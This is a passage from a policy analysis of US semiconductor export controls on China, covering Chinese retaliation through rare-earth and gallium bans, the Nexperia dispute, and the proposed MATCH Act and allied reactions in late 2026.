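Huang and other critics argue that Chinese production will grow faster because of the controls. On this view, a Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to put up with Huawei's, and each sale keeps China dependent on American technology. Epoch AI describes how denial could help Huawei improve its product, as Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's and report the faults they find in its software. Something like this has begun. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

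Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. CNAS points to Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan to build a domestic chip industry, and to the tens of billions of dollars the government has spent since. CNAS accepts that the controls intensified this effort. It also argues that selling chipmaking machines to China helps Chinese toolmakers, because Chinese engineers learn from operating and servicing the machines.

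Rhodium Group's scenarios allow a rough test of how much the disagreement matters. If Huang is entirely right, strict controls always lead to fast growth in Chinese production and a more open policy always leads to slow growth. The American advantage in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, but strict controls would give the United States a larger advantage in the meantime (twelvefold in 2027, compared with sevenfold). Huang's argument could still hold for the 2030s, when a stronger Chinese industry might catch up, but it is not evidence that the controls would fail this decade.

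The H200 sales are the closest thing to an experiment on whether exports keep China dependent on American chips. The United States allowed the sales, but Roll Call reports that Chinese companies bought very few of the chips. Chinese developers want Nvidia chips enough to rent and smuggle them in large numbers, so the low sales suggest that Beijing was willing to accept a shortage to protect its own industry. This seriously weakens Huang's argument. He could answer that Beijing became this determined only after the United States showed that it might cut off supplies, and the evidence doesn't rule that out.

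Being free to buy foreign tools has not always stopped China from developing its own. Huawei began stacking processor dies in its phone chips in 2026 and plans to do the same in its AI chips from 2030. Most of the machines for bonding the dies are outside the US export rules, and Chinese companies have bought many of them. Epoch AI notes that China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch supplier, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. The Chinese toolmaker Naura still introduced its own bonding machine in March 2026, though it may have been preparing for future controls.

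Some evidence also supports the argument about learning from imports. Chinese companies have had many foreign etching and deposition tools to study, and ChinaTalk judges that domestic versions are at or near the level needed for advanced chips. The companies have never received an EUV machine and have no equivalent of their own. But lithography is also much harder to copy, so this comparison probably exaggerates how much the imports taught them.

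Better evidence should arrive in the next two years. Before the November rule, SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2027. If denial speeds up Chinese production, CXMT should exceed that figure, and SMIC should improve its yields faster than it did before. If production stays on the earlier path, it was probably limited by a lack of machines and experience, which extra demand for Chinese chips cannot quickly fix. Researchers would also need to compare companies that relied on rented Nvidia chips with those that already used Huawei's. If only the first group falls behind, the cause is more likely to be the rental rule than American efforts to stop distillation, which should affect both groups.

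## What do the controls cost, and how can China retaliate?

Export controls cost the coalition's companies sales, and they give China a reason to withhold goods that coalition members need. The lost sales have been bearable so far because AI companies want more chips than the industry can make. Chinese retaliation has done more visible harm, much of it to countries that did not write the rules China was responding to.

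### Lost sales

China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that cites the company's annual report. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* puts the share at 27%, compared with 16% for the United States. ASML expects China's share to be about 20% in 2026. If total sales stayed the same, sales to China would fall by about €3 billion and sales to other countries would have to grow by 13%.

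Other toolmakers depended on China even more. In financial years that ended in 2025, Tokyo Electron made about 40% of its sales there, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA roughly a third each. Chinese factories had inflated these shares by stockpiling tools, so the controls are not the only reason for any later decline.

Nvidia has lost most of its Chinese business. China accounted for about 13% of its revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025. After the United States restricted exports of its H20 chip that April, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The US government has since allowed H200 sales, but Chinese companies have bought few, so the Chinese government is now responsible for part of the loss.

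AI demand reduces what the controls cost toolmakers, because those with full order books can sell the machines they cannot sell to China to other customers. CSIS cites forecasts that data centres will account for 70% of demand for memory chips in 2026, and memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter, so memory makers have good reason to buy more equipment. But once toolmakers no longer have a backlog of orders, every machine they cannot sell to China is a lost sale. CSIS reports a broad expectation that the memory shortage will last well into the 2030s, while Epoch AI expects it to last through 2027. The chip industry has gone through many booms and slumps, so a government should not assume that its companies will always have other customers.

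Some Chinese customers may also never return. In December 2025 China began requiring its chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. This rule threatens ASML less than it threatens makers of other equipment, because Chinese lithography tools meet only about 1% of the country's lithography needs. Tokyo Electron and Lam face Chinese rivals whose etching and deposition tools are already nearly good enough.

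Service revenue is harder to replace than machine sales, because a machine already installed in Shanghai cannot be moved to a Korean customer. If China's share of ASML's service and upgrade revenue matched its share of total sales, ASML would earn about €2.4 billion a year from that work in China. The MATCH Act would put much of that revenue at risk.

Chip buyers could also face higher prices. China's main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML equipment, and CSIS warns that cutting off their supply would raise memory prices further. The increase could be considerable while memory is scarce.

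### China's choke points

China is strongest in processed materials and simple components. The newsletter article *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (Global Rift, 2026) says that China mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines more than 90% of them. The other shares in the table are approximate, and the replacement times are rough estimates of how long the coalition would need to cover most of its own demand.

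| Product | Main uses | China's share | Estimated time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium | Strong magnets for electric vehicles, wind turbines, missiles and precision motors | More than 90% of refining for rare earths as a whole | 5 years or more |
| Gallium | Chips for radar, radio and power supplies | Nearly all primary production | 2 to 4 years |
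| Germanium | Optical fibre, infrared lenses and some radio chips | More than half of refined output | 2 to 4 years |
| Processed graphite | Battery electrodes | About nine-tenths of battery-grade material | 3 to 5 years |
| Older-generation chips | Cars, appliances and industrial machines | About a third of manufacturing capacity | Months for a similar part, 2 to 4 years for new factories |

A ban on these metals would do its damage through the machines, power equipment and fibre links that chip factories and data centres need. It would not immediately stop TSMC's production lines, because a leading AI processor contains very little of the metals.

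Gallium is a by-product of aluminium refining, and germanium comes mostly from zinc refining and coal ash. Existing plants outside China could recover more of both, but their owners need to be confident about future prices. If a company built a gallium plant during a Chinese ban and China then lifted the ban, cheap Chinese gallium could bankrupt it. Heavy rare earths are harder to replace, because they are so chemically similar that separating them takes hundreds of steps and a lot of experience.

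These materials are also hard to control because a trader in a third country can buy gallium and resell it, much as smugglers do with GPUs. China's broadest rare-earth rules tried to address this by claiming authority over foreign products.

### Two years of measures and countermeasures

China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States in December 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and tightened its equipment rules. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium.

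The United States next targeted subsidiaries, which companies on the Entity List could often use to avoid the restrictions. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which applied a listed company's restrictions to any company in which it owned at least 50%. The rule covered thousands more firms without naming them, so exporters had to find out who owned their customers.

In October China added five more rare earths to its controls, along with some battery technology and industrial diamonds. It also claimed authority over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift compares this claim to long-standing US controls on foreign-made chips.

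Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce within weeks. The United States cut tariffs and suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, while China paused its October controls and promised to act against chemicals used to make fentanyl (Tan, 2026, *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*). China also suspended the gallium ban but kept its April licensing requirements. It had used restrictions on minerals to get the United States to suspend an export control, which is the best evidence that this kind of retaliation works.

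China strengthened its legal tools during the truce. In April 2026 it issued its Regulations on Industrial Chain and Supply Chain Security, which took effect immediately. According to CSIS, they combine separate powers, such as export controls and measures against foreign sanctions, in a single framework. CSIS expects Beijing to use these powers sooner if the United States passes a sweeping law against Chinese chipmakers.

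When the one-year suspensions were about to end in November 2026, the two governments extended them for only two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the American rule on hold until 10 January 2027. China suspended its October controls until the same date (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It also extended its suspension of penalties on 27 American firms and of port fees on US-linked ships (The Express Tribune, *China extends US trade truce by two months*, 2026). The suspension of the gallium ban had a later deadline and now runs until 27 January (Wang, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

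| Measure | Introduced | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for US military users |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
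| Chinese supply-chain security regulations | April 2026 | In force |
| US rule on remote access to chips | November 2026 | In force |

On 17 November, soon after the truce was extended, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with the remote-access rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The following week China extended the suspension of its gallium ban anyway. It apparently valued the truce more than immediate retaliation, but it can reconsider at the January deadlines. If the US defence bill becomes law in December, China can retaliate by letting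 its suspensions expire.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes cheap, basic chips for car airbags, lights and power systems. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, has been on the US Entity List since December 2024. Nexperia made wafers in Germany and Britain, but about 70% of its shipments came from an assembly plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

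The Affiliates Rule would have extended Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia. At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government used a Cold War emergency law to forbid changes to Nexperia's assets, technology or staff for a year. An Amsterdam court soon suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who founded Wingtech, and put Wingtech's voting rights under an administrator. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. But Tan cites court documents in which Dutch officials told Nexperia it might get an exemption from the US restrictions if it removed Zhang.

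China then stopped Nexperia's Chinese plants and their subcontractors from exporting, and told the staff there to ignore orders from the Netherlands. By late October, Volvo and Volkswagen had warned that they might have to close factories. CSIS reports that Honda shut down production in Mexico.

A chip worth a few cents can hold up car production because carmakers cannot quickly certify a replacement. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 cars a day, each worth €30,000 and containing €15 of Nexperia parts. An export ban costs China's side €15,000 a day in sales to that factory but can hold up €30 million worth of cars a day.

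China began allowing chips to be exported again on 1 November 2025, after its truce with the United States. The Dutch government later dropped its order as a goodwill gesture, but the court's measures stayed in place and the company remained divided. The Dutch headquarters cannot use the Chinese assembly plants, and the Chinese subsidiary cannot get wafers from Europe. According to Tan, European carmakers did not find a way around the shortage until January 2026.

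In July the Chinese and Dutch governments agreed that Wingtech and Nexperia should settle the matter through consultation (Wang, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*, 2026), but the companies went to court instead. Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan ($1.12 billion) from Nexperia and others (China Daily, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). Nexperia wants $2 billion from Wingtech and its Chinese units for building a competing supply chain (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026).

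On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia and to withdraw two of its claims in China, with fines of up to €300 million. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials running Nexperia may now look for outside investors. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China.

Each half of the company is working to replace the other. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. The Chinese side began looking for new wafers in late 2025, started trial production in July and August 2026, and expects its three main product lines to have a fully Chinese supply chain by the end of the year. It uses larger wafers that hold more than twice as many chips, and it has cut some prices. For simple chips, then, a determined company can replace a foreign supplier in about a year. The Dutch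 action was meant to keep technology in Europe, but it has also created a new competitor for Europe.

Tan attributes the dispute to unilateral American rules. The Affiliates Rule clearly mattered, but restricting a Chinese owner's control of its own company would probably have angered Beijing even without the rule. The stronger point is that the United States negotiated the truce with China while Dutch and other foreign companies suffered much of the damage.

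### China's case against the controls

China's main legal objection is that the United States claims authority over business outside its territory, which Chinese officials call "long-arm jurisdiction". In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun says that the United States stretches national security too far and interferes in normal trade between China and other countries. China also argues that the November rule broke understandings between the two presidents. It had already challenged the chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The organization's rules generally forbid export restrictions and discrimination between members, with an exception for security, and the United States maintains that each country judges its own security needs.

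The economic argument against the controls is that markets created the chip supply chain and governments should not break it up. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Chow that "the law of the market and the choices of businesses" had shaped global supply chains. Chen quotes Chinese scholars who add that ASML could not have grown to its present size by selling only to Europe, and that conflicting national rules make companies abandon legitimate projects. In their view, Washington is making its allies pay for its rivalry with China.

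China's objection to long-arm jurisdiction has some merit, and the Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act for a similar reason. China weakened it, though, by applying its own October 2025 rules to foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. China also weakens its appeal to free markets by requiring its factories to buy domestic equipment. Chinese officials say their mineral controls protect national security and international stability, and American officials give a similar justification for chip controls.

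### Could allies protect one another?

Stockpiles are the cheapest protection. If a country used 20 tonnes of gallium a year at $1,000 a kilogram, a two-year reserve would cost $40 million. In the car factory example, Nexperia parts for 90 days of production would cost €1.35 million, slightly more than the value of an hour's output if the factory ran around the clock. But it is hard to know which of thousands of parts to store, and carmakers have kept their stocks small for decades. Allies could agree on minimum reserves and lend materials to a member that China cut off.

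Compensation would be more expensive and harder to calculate. If ASML's Chinese sales fell by €3 billion, the Dutch government would have to show how much of the fall came from export controls rather than China's rule on domestic equipment. A fund could more easily pay for something specific, such as a new assembly plant. Tan proposes that allies invest together in such plants, so that the first country to leave China does not bear the whole cost while others wait.

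Tan also proposes that if China stopped exporting Nexperia chips, all members would respond jointly by restricting exports of goods China needs, such as machine tools, chemicals and aircraft parts. The United States and the EU each buy 15% to 16% of China's exports, so together they have considerable bargaining power. But China would believe the threat only if every member seemed ready to carry it out. Since EU sanctions need unanimity, one government worried about its own carmakers could block the EU's part.

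The existing arrangements are much weaker. The G7 set up a Coordination Platform on Economic Coercion in 2023, and Pax Silica aims to strengthen chip supply chains, but neither commits its members to send supplies or money to a targeted member or to retaliate on its behalf. Since 2023, the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument has allowed it to answer economic pressure with tariffs and limits on market access, but this protects only EU members.

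Earlier warning would have almost no downside. Dutch officials knew the Affiliates Rule was coming, but Tan argues that Washington presented it more as a demand to remove Zhang than as a chance to prepare together. If the allies had discussed likely Chinese responses first, they could have seen how much of Nexperia's output passed through Dongguan and told carmakers to build up stocks before the rule came out.

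## Will allies adopt the same controls?

The United States has repeatedly asked its allies to match its controls on chipmaking equipment, and they have usually followed late and in part. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would set them a deadline. If an allied government had not adopted equivalent rules by then, the United States would apply its own rules to that country's products. Senators Pete Ricketts (Republican) and Andy Kim (Democrat) introduced the bill in April 2026, and Michael Baumgartner (Republican) introduced it in the House. Chalfant (2026), in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, reported in August that the MATCH Act had become part of the Senate's defence bill. By 9 December, it was in the negotiated version of the defence bill, which was still awaiting votes.

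### From negotiation to American jurisdiction

The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would first give the Commerce and State Departments 60 days to list the equipment and, separately, the Chinese factories that need controls. A machine would generally go on the equipment list if no hostile country made a comparable one in large numbers. This is a sensible test, because withholding a tool that China already makes well would only cost allied companies sales. Officials would repeat the review every year but would still judge Chinese production as it was when the law took effect, so a machine could stay on the list after Chinese companies had learned to make it.

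American diplomats would meanwhile ask each allied country that makes listed equipment to adopt two kinds of control. The first would ban sales of that equipment to anyone in China. The second would ban almost all supplies and repairs to the listed factories, including ordinary parts that other Chinese buyers could still get.

After 150 days, officials would have to tell Congress which allies had not complied. They would then extend US controls to those countries' products, either through the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) and similar claims of authority or by restricting the American components that foreign toolmakers buy. They could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to adopt the controls. If the president signed such a law on 20 December 2026, the Netherlands would have until 19 May 2027 to comply, or 17 August with the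 full extension. After that, ASML would need American permission to ship an immersion lithography machine from the Netherlands to Shanghai, which US officials would refuse.

The United States could lift its controls on an ally that later complied, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules. The law would expire after five years.

### How the bill changed

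Baumgartner replaced the text within three weeks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gave allies more time and officials more discretion. The December text returned to the shorter deadline, according to the South Korean newspaper 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026).

| | Original, 2 April | House substitute, 20 April | Defence bill, 8 December |
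|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | Not clear from first reports |
| Tools | All immersion DUV machines, tools for the vertical connections in memory stacks, very cold etching, cobalt deposition, and equipment already controlled | Categories in the US control list, plus equipment that already faces a presumption of refusal | Immersion DUV machines, advanced hybrid bonding and thermocompression bonding tools, among others |
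| Chinese firms | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, the foundry Hua Hong, Chinese toolmakers, and partners of all these | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC if already under US restrictions, and Chinese toolmakers | Not clear from first reports |
| Licences for equipment | Refuse all | Presume refusal | Ban on several tools that companies may now sell |
| Servicing of listed factories | Refuse all | Require a licence | Not clear from first reports |
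| Existing foreign-owned factories in China | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

Both April versions also cover any other Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips, so the substitute would still cover Huawei and Hua Hong factories that make them. But the original also included every factory that Huawei had ever owned, controlled or directed, even one making older chips. Under the substitute, officials would first have to show that a Huawei factory made advanced chips, which Huawei could try to hide.

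The change on servicing matters more. Both texts define servicing broadly enough to include remote diagnosis, software updates, staff training and advice on maintenance. Under the original, an ASML engineer in the Netherlands could not help SMIC fix a machine even by video call. The substitute would require a licence for the same call. Officials might grant one for safety repairs, or if they thought a complete withdrawal of servicing would push Chinese engineers to learn the work faster.

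The Senate's version of the bill was stricter than the House's. The pseudonymous lithography blogger @lithos_graphein (2026) wrote in November, in *Lithography War*, that the Senate version would end all servicing of immersion machines. Servicing still appears to be at risk, because Boero (2026), in *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*, lists it among the business that ASML could lose. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the original bill.

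The December text adds hybrid and thermocompression bonding tools, which join dies and memory layers into stacks. Present US rules do not cover most of these tools. Controlling them would make it harder for Huawei to stack its processors and for CXMT to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Baumgartner's June proposal for the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), also made concessions to allies. Officials would have had to consult allies when drawing up the lists and could have kept their findings on allied compliance confidential. Confidentiality could help a government that wants to cooperate without announcing that its policy is aimed at China, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether that government was refusing licences.

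### The Netherlands and the European Union

The Dutch government is the bill's most outspoken allied opponent. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary" in early December because rules and agreements already exist, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had suggested the bill was too broad and might have to wait. Congressional leaders included the bill in the text they published that evening. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma left for Washington the next day for two days of talks.

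Sjoerdsma mainly argues that the Dutch government should decide what Dutch companies export. The government has used that authority to restrict ASML several times since 2019, so it does not object to controls as such. It also has commercial reasons to object to these ones. JPMorgan estimates that they could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to the Taiwanese report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). ASML now publicly opposes the bill and, Boero reports, fears that the effects would spread through the whole chip industry. The Dutch are also cautious because of the dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch company. China stopped exports from Nexperia's factories after the Dutch government intervened in the company.

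Maroš Šefčovič, the European trade commissioner, said allies should agree on export controls through consultation rather than have one side impose them. According to 葉, trade ministers from EU countries have also complained, and a senior European official said the White House answered European questions by calling the bill Congress's own initiative. This answer lets the administration benefit from the threat without taking responsibility for it. It also gives European diplomats little to negotiate, because the officials they normally deal with say the decision is not theirs.

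Controls on components would affect Germany because Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines. The House substitute would have officials consider whether optics and lasers are choke points. A US rule on components would let Washington stop Zeiss from supplying China despite Germany's reluctance to do so. But German companies also need Chinese parts, as Volkswagen's trouble with Nexperia chips showed, so the government has reason to fear Chinese retaliation even if Zeiss finds other customers.

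France has less equipment revenue to lose, but it has long argued that Europe should depend less on decisions made in Washington, and it has its own national controls on some chip technology. It would therefore probably support the Dutch on principle, though ABC News reports only that "other European nations" back them, without naming any. European support also has limits. The EU could in principle use its Anti-Coercion Instrument against American pressure as well as Chinese, but this would risk a trade conflict with the country that supplies most of Europe's AI chips and much of its defence.

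### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan's toolmakers face much the same risk as ASML. Both IO+ and 葉 name Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon, but neither reports a position from the Japanese government. Japan has reason to be wary of new controls, since Tokyo Electron has relied heavily on Chinese customers and China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010. But Japan also depends on American forces for its defence and has more to fear from a stronger Chinese military than the Netherlands does. In 2023 it adopted equipment controls while insisting that they did not target China. A similar arrangement now, with public rules for all destinations and a private understanding about refusals, would probably suit Japan better than an open dispute or an American rule on Japanese goods.

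South Korea's main concern is its companies' factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, while SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. These factories produce a large share of both companies' output and need new machines to stay competitive. If suppliers could not deliver them, the companies would eventually have to close factories worth billions of dollars or sell them, perhaps to Chinese rivals.

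The bill reduces this risk by exempting factories that exist when the law takes effect, if the company that owns and runs them and its ultimate parent are both headquartered outside China and the other countries of concern. Samsung could keep buying tools for its Xi'an factory, but the exemption would not cover a new factory or pass to a Chinese buyer. Under other US rules, the companies also still need permission to import American tools. At the end of 2025, Washington replaced their open-ended permission with annual approvals, which it can withhold.

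The exemption protects Korean chipmakers but not Korean toolmakers. Hanmi Semiconductor is a leading supplier of the thermocompression bonders used to make HBM, so the December text could stop it from supplying CXMT. The South Korean government may accept this, since CXMT competes with Samsung and SK Hynix. The government amended its export law in 2024 so that it could join such controls, but has been slow to use the power.

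Taiwan perhaps has the least reason to resist. It depends on American weapons, put Huawei and SMIC on its own export blacklist in 2025, and makes few of the controlled machines. TSMC's factory in Nanjing also appears to qualify for the exemption. Smaller Taiwanese firms that sell parts and materials to Chinese chipmakers could still lose business, but Taiwan disagrees more sharply with Washington over how much of TSMC's production should move to the United States.

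### The argument between Washington and The Hague

The American case rests on the delays and gaps that resulted when Washington relied on persuasion. China stockpiled machines while the Dutch and Japanese governments prepared their 2023 rules, and Dutch and Japanese companies still repair equipment in advanced Chinese factories that American toolmakers are barred from servicing. American Compass, a conservative policy group that joined two others in supporting the bill, wrote to House leaders that the Chinese Communist Party is exploiting these gaps. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) likewise argues that the United States must rally its partners to keep militarily important equipment from China.

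The argument is convincing for immersion lithography, because SMIC still depends on imported machines and no Chinese supplier can replace them in quantity. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) says that China's own immersion tools are not ready for production, but that American and allied servicing is helping to improve them. The argument is weaker for etching and deposition, where Chinese suppliers can increasingly replace imported tools.

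Chiu also argues that existing US rules offer a response. One possibility, which the House substitute mentions, is General Prohibition 10. This rule forbids anyone to service an item covered by US export law if they know that someone exported or used it illegally. If SMIC had diverted a machine to a forbidden production line, ASML could break existing US law by repairing it. However, BIS would need evidence about individual machines, while the MATCH Act would cover whole factories.

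If ASML stopped supporting its lithography machines in China, their owners could use some for spare parts and take others apart to copy them. @lithos_graphein estimates that 350 advanced machines are operating there and complains that nobody in Washington has addressed what would happen to them after ASML left. Chinese companies can already study the machines, but they have more reason to be careful while ASML keeps the machines running.

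The Dutch case is partly about democratic authority. A Dutch government must answer to its own parliament for lost jobs and Chinese retaliation, but under the MATCH Act, American legislators would make the decision that caused them. If the Netherlands accepted this for lithography, it would find it harder to object when Congress wanted to restrict something else. Coercion may also lead to poor enforcement, because a government that adopts a rule under threat has little reason to look hard for violations.

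Dutch authority over ASML's exports does not settle whether the machines should go to China, because the sales also affect the security of Japan, Taiwan and the United States, whose citizens cannot vote in Dutch elections. The Dutch objection would be stronger if the government also explained how its own rules would deal with immersion machines and servicing. Jetten's view that existing agreements are sufficient is hard to reconcile with SMIC's continued use of both the machines and the servicing.

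Allies also accuse Washington of asking them for restraint while licensing American companies' sales to China, such as those of Nvidia's H200 chips. The December bill would partly preserve this difference. It would ban sales of the most powerful chips but let officials approve sales of less powerful ones, up to half the quantity of the same product that American customers receive, if they notified Congress at least 15 days beforehand (부산일보). ASML would have no similar quota for its older immersion machines.

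American officials could reply that a lithography machine makes chips for decades, while a GPU soon becomes obsolete. That is a good technical reason to treat the two differently, but it does not explain why the United States should collect a share of Nvidia's sales to China while the Netherlands gets nothing for giving up ASML's. The House substitute also forbade any extension of the deadline that would harm American companies' technology leadership relative to allied competitors. That clause would reassure American toolmakers, but it gives allies reason to suspect a commercial motive.

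### What worked between 2019 and 2024

Washington usually combined threats with incentives, and some allies were already worried about China. The record does not show that either approach always works better than the other.

| Case | Main method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines, 2019 | Shared intelligence, on top of an agreed international control | The Netherlands let ASML's licence expire |
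| Huawei's chips from TSMC, 2020 | American authority over foreign-made chips | TSMC stopped supplying Huawei |
| Advanced chipmaking equipment, 2023 | Negotiation after the US had restricted its own firms | Japan and the Netherlands followed in 9 and 11 months, with narrower rules |
| Older immersion machines, 2023–2024 | American authority over some ASML sales | The Netherlands introduced its own licences about a year later |
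| Zeiss components, 2024 | A diplomatic request | Germany was reluctant to act |
| HBM and equipment, December 2024 | American authority, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands | The rules applied directly to South Korean products |

The controls on older immersion machines are the closest precedent for the MATCH Act. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over sales of some of these machines to advanced Chinese factories. When the Netherlands adopted its own licensing requirement in September 2024, ASML could apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government. US pressure did lead to a Dutch rule, but part of the rule's appeal was that it returned the decision to the Dutch government. The rule also fell short of a ban, which is why Congress is arguing about the same machines two years later.

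Washington can easily share intelligence, and doing so may have helped in 2019, though an international control already existed and few Chinese factories were ready to use EUV. It would probably be less persuasive now, because the Dutch already know the American argument and disagree with the remedy. Market access is a stronger incentive. Exemptions from US rules were valuable to Japanese and Dutch companies in 2024, and Washington could add tariff relief or easier access to American chips. Compensation would address the Dutch complaint most directly, but the House texts would provide no money and would only require a report on what incentives allies might need. Giving allies a vote on the list of controlled tools would address the objection about authority, but Baumgartner's June proposal offered only consultation.

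A simple calculation shows how incentives and threats can reinforce each other. Suppose that adopting the American rules would cost an ally €2 billion a year in lost profits and €0.5 billion from Chinese retaliation. If the ally refused and Washington applied its rules anyway, it would lose the same €2 billion and another €1 billion from penalties and intrusive checks. China would presumably direct its retaliation at the United States instead. If p is the probability that Washington carries out its threat, refusing costs the ally less when:

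p × (2 + 1) < 2 + 0.5, so p < 83%

The ally would comply only if it thought the threat was more than 83% likely to be carried out. If Washington offered benefits worth €1 billion a year for compliance, the net cost of complying would fall to €1.5 billion and the threshold to 50%. These illustrative amounts show why an ally might prefer to let Washington impose a rule and take the blame.

The MATCH Act would make the threat more believable by putting the deadline into law. But a president who disliked the policy could still grant the extension, accept weak allied rules as equivalent or enforce the American ones loosely.

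### How to tell whether the threat works

If Congress passes the bill, new Dutch and Japanese licence rules for the listed tools would be an early sign of success. Licensing decisions would be better evidence, since a government can require a licence and still approve every application. Within a year, customs records should show that immersion machines are no longer reaching Chinese-owned factories. If the final law covers servicing, allied engineers should also have stopped repairing the machines there by then.

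A fall in ASML's total Chinese sales would be much weaker evidence. Even before the law could have any effect, the company expected China's share of its sales to shrink in 2026, and China is telling its factories to buy domestic equipment. Sales of immersion machines are a better measure because Chinese suppliers cannot yet replace them.

A surge in shipments before the deadline would be a bad sign. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in two months of 2023, just before the allied rules took effect. At that rate, it would import about $7.5 billion more in the 90 days between the December deadline and the one in the House substitute. The shorter deadline would allow fewer of these imports, but it would also give parliaments and companies less time to prepare. The United States could reduce any surge by persuading allies to limit deliveries during the negotiations.

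The law would expire after five years if the final text keeps that provision. Its expiry would be a harder test of whether allies had come to share the American view, because those that had acted only under pressure would be free to drop their controls.

### Could toolmakers do without American parts?

A toolmaker could also redesign its products to escape US jurisdiction. ASML's immersion machines use lasers from its American subsidiary Cymer, and it might replace them with lasers from Gigaphoton in Japan. It would then have to requalify the machines, and replacing the lasers would not be enough, because both April versions of the bill, like the BIS rules of December 2024, could cover a machine that contains a single chip made with American tools. Officials could also presume that a machine contains such a chip, so ASML would in effect have to show that every chip in the machine's control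 system came from a production line without American tools. Almost no such production lines exist.

A complete redesign is therefore unlikely within five years, especially for lithography. Tokyo Electron might find it easier to remove American parts from simpler machines, but it would have the same problem with chips. Partial changes are more plausible. A company might choose Japanese or European suppliers for each new model, which would reduce the harm Washington could do by withholding components and make future redesigns easier.

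After the United States put commercial satellites under its strict arms-export rules in 1999, the European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space developed satellites that it marketed as free of the controlled American parts, and China launched several. The United States moved most commercial satellites back to looser controls in 2014, partly because its own suppliers were losing business. Makers of chipmaking tools would need longer to design out American parts, because their tools contain far more American technology that is hard to replace. A Dutch or Japanese government that felt coerced could subsidise the work, and American component makers would then lose sales on all of those toolmakers' machines, including the ones sold outside China.

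## What form could a lasting coalition take?

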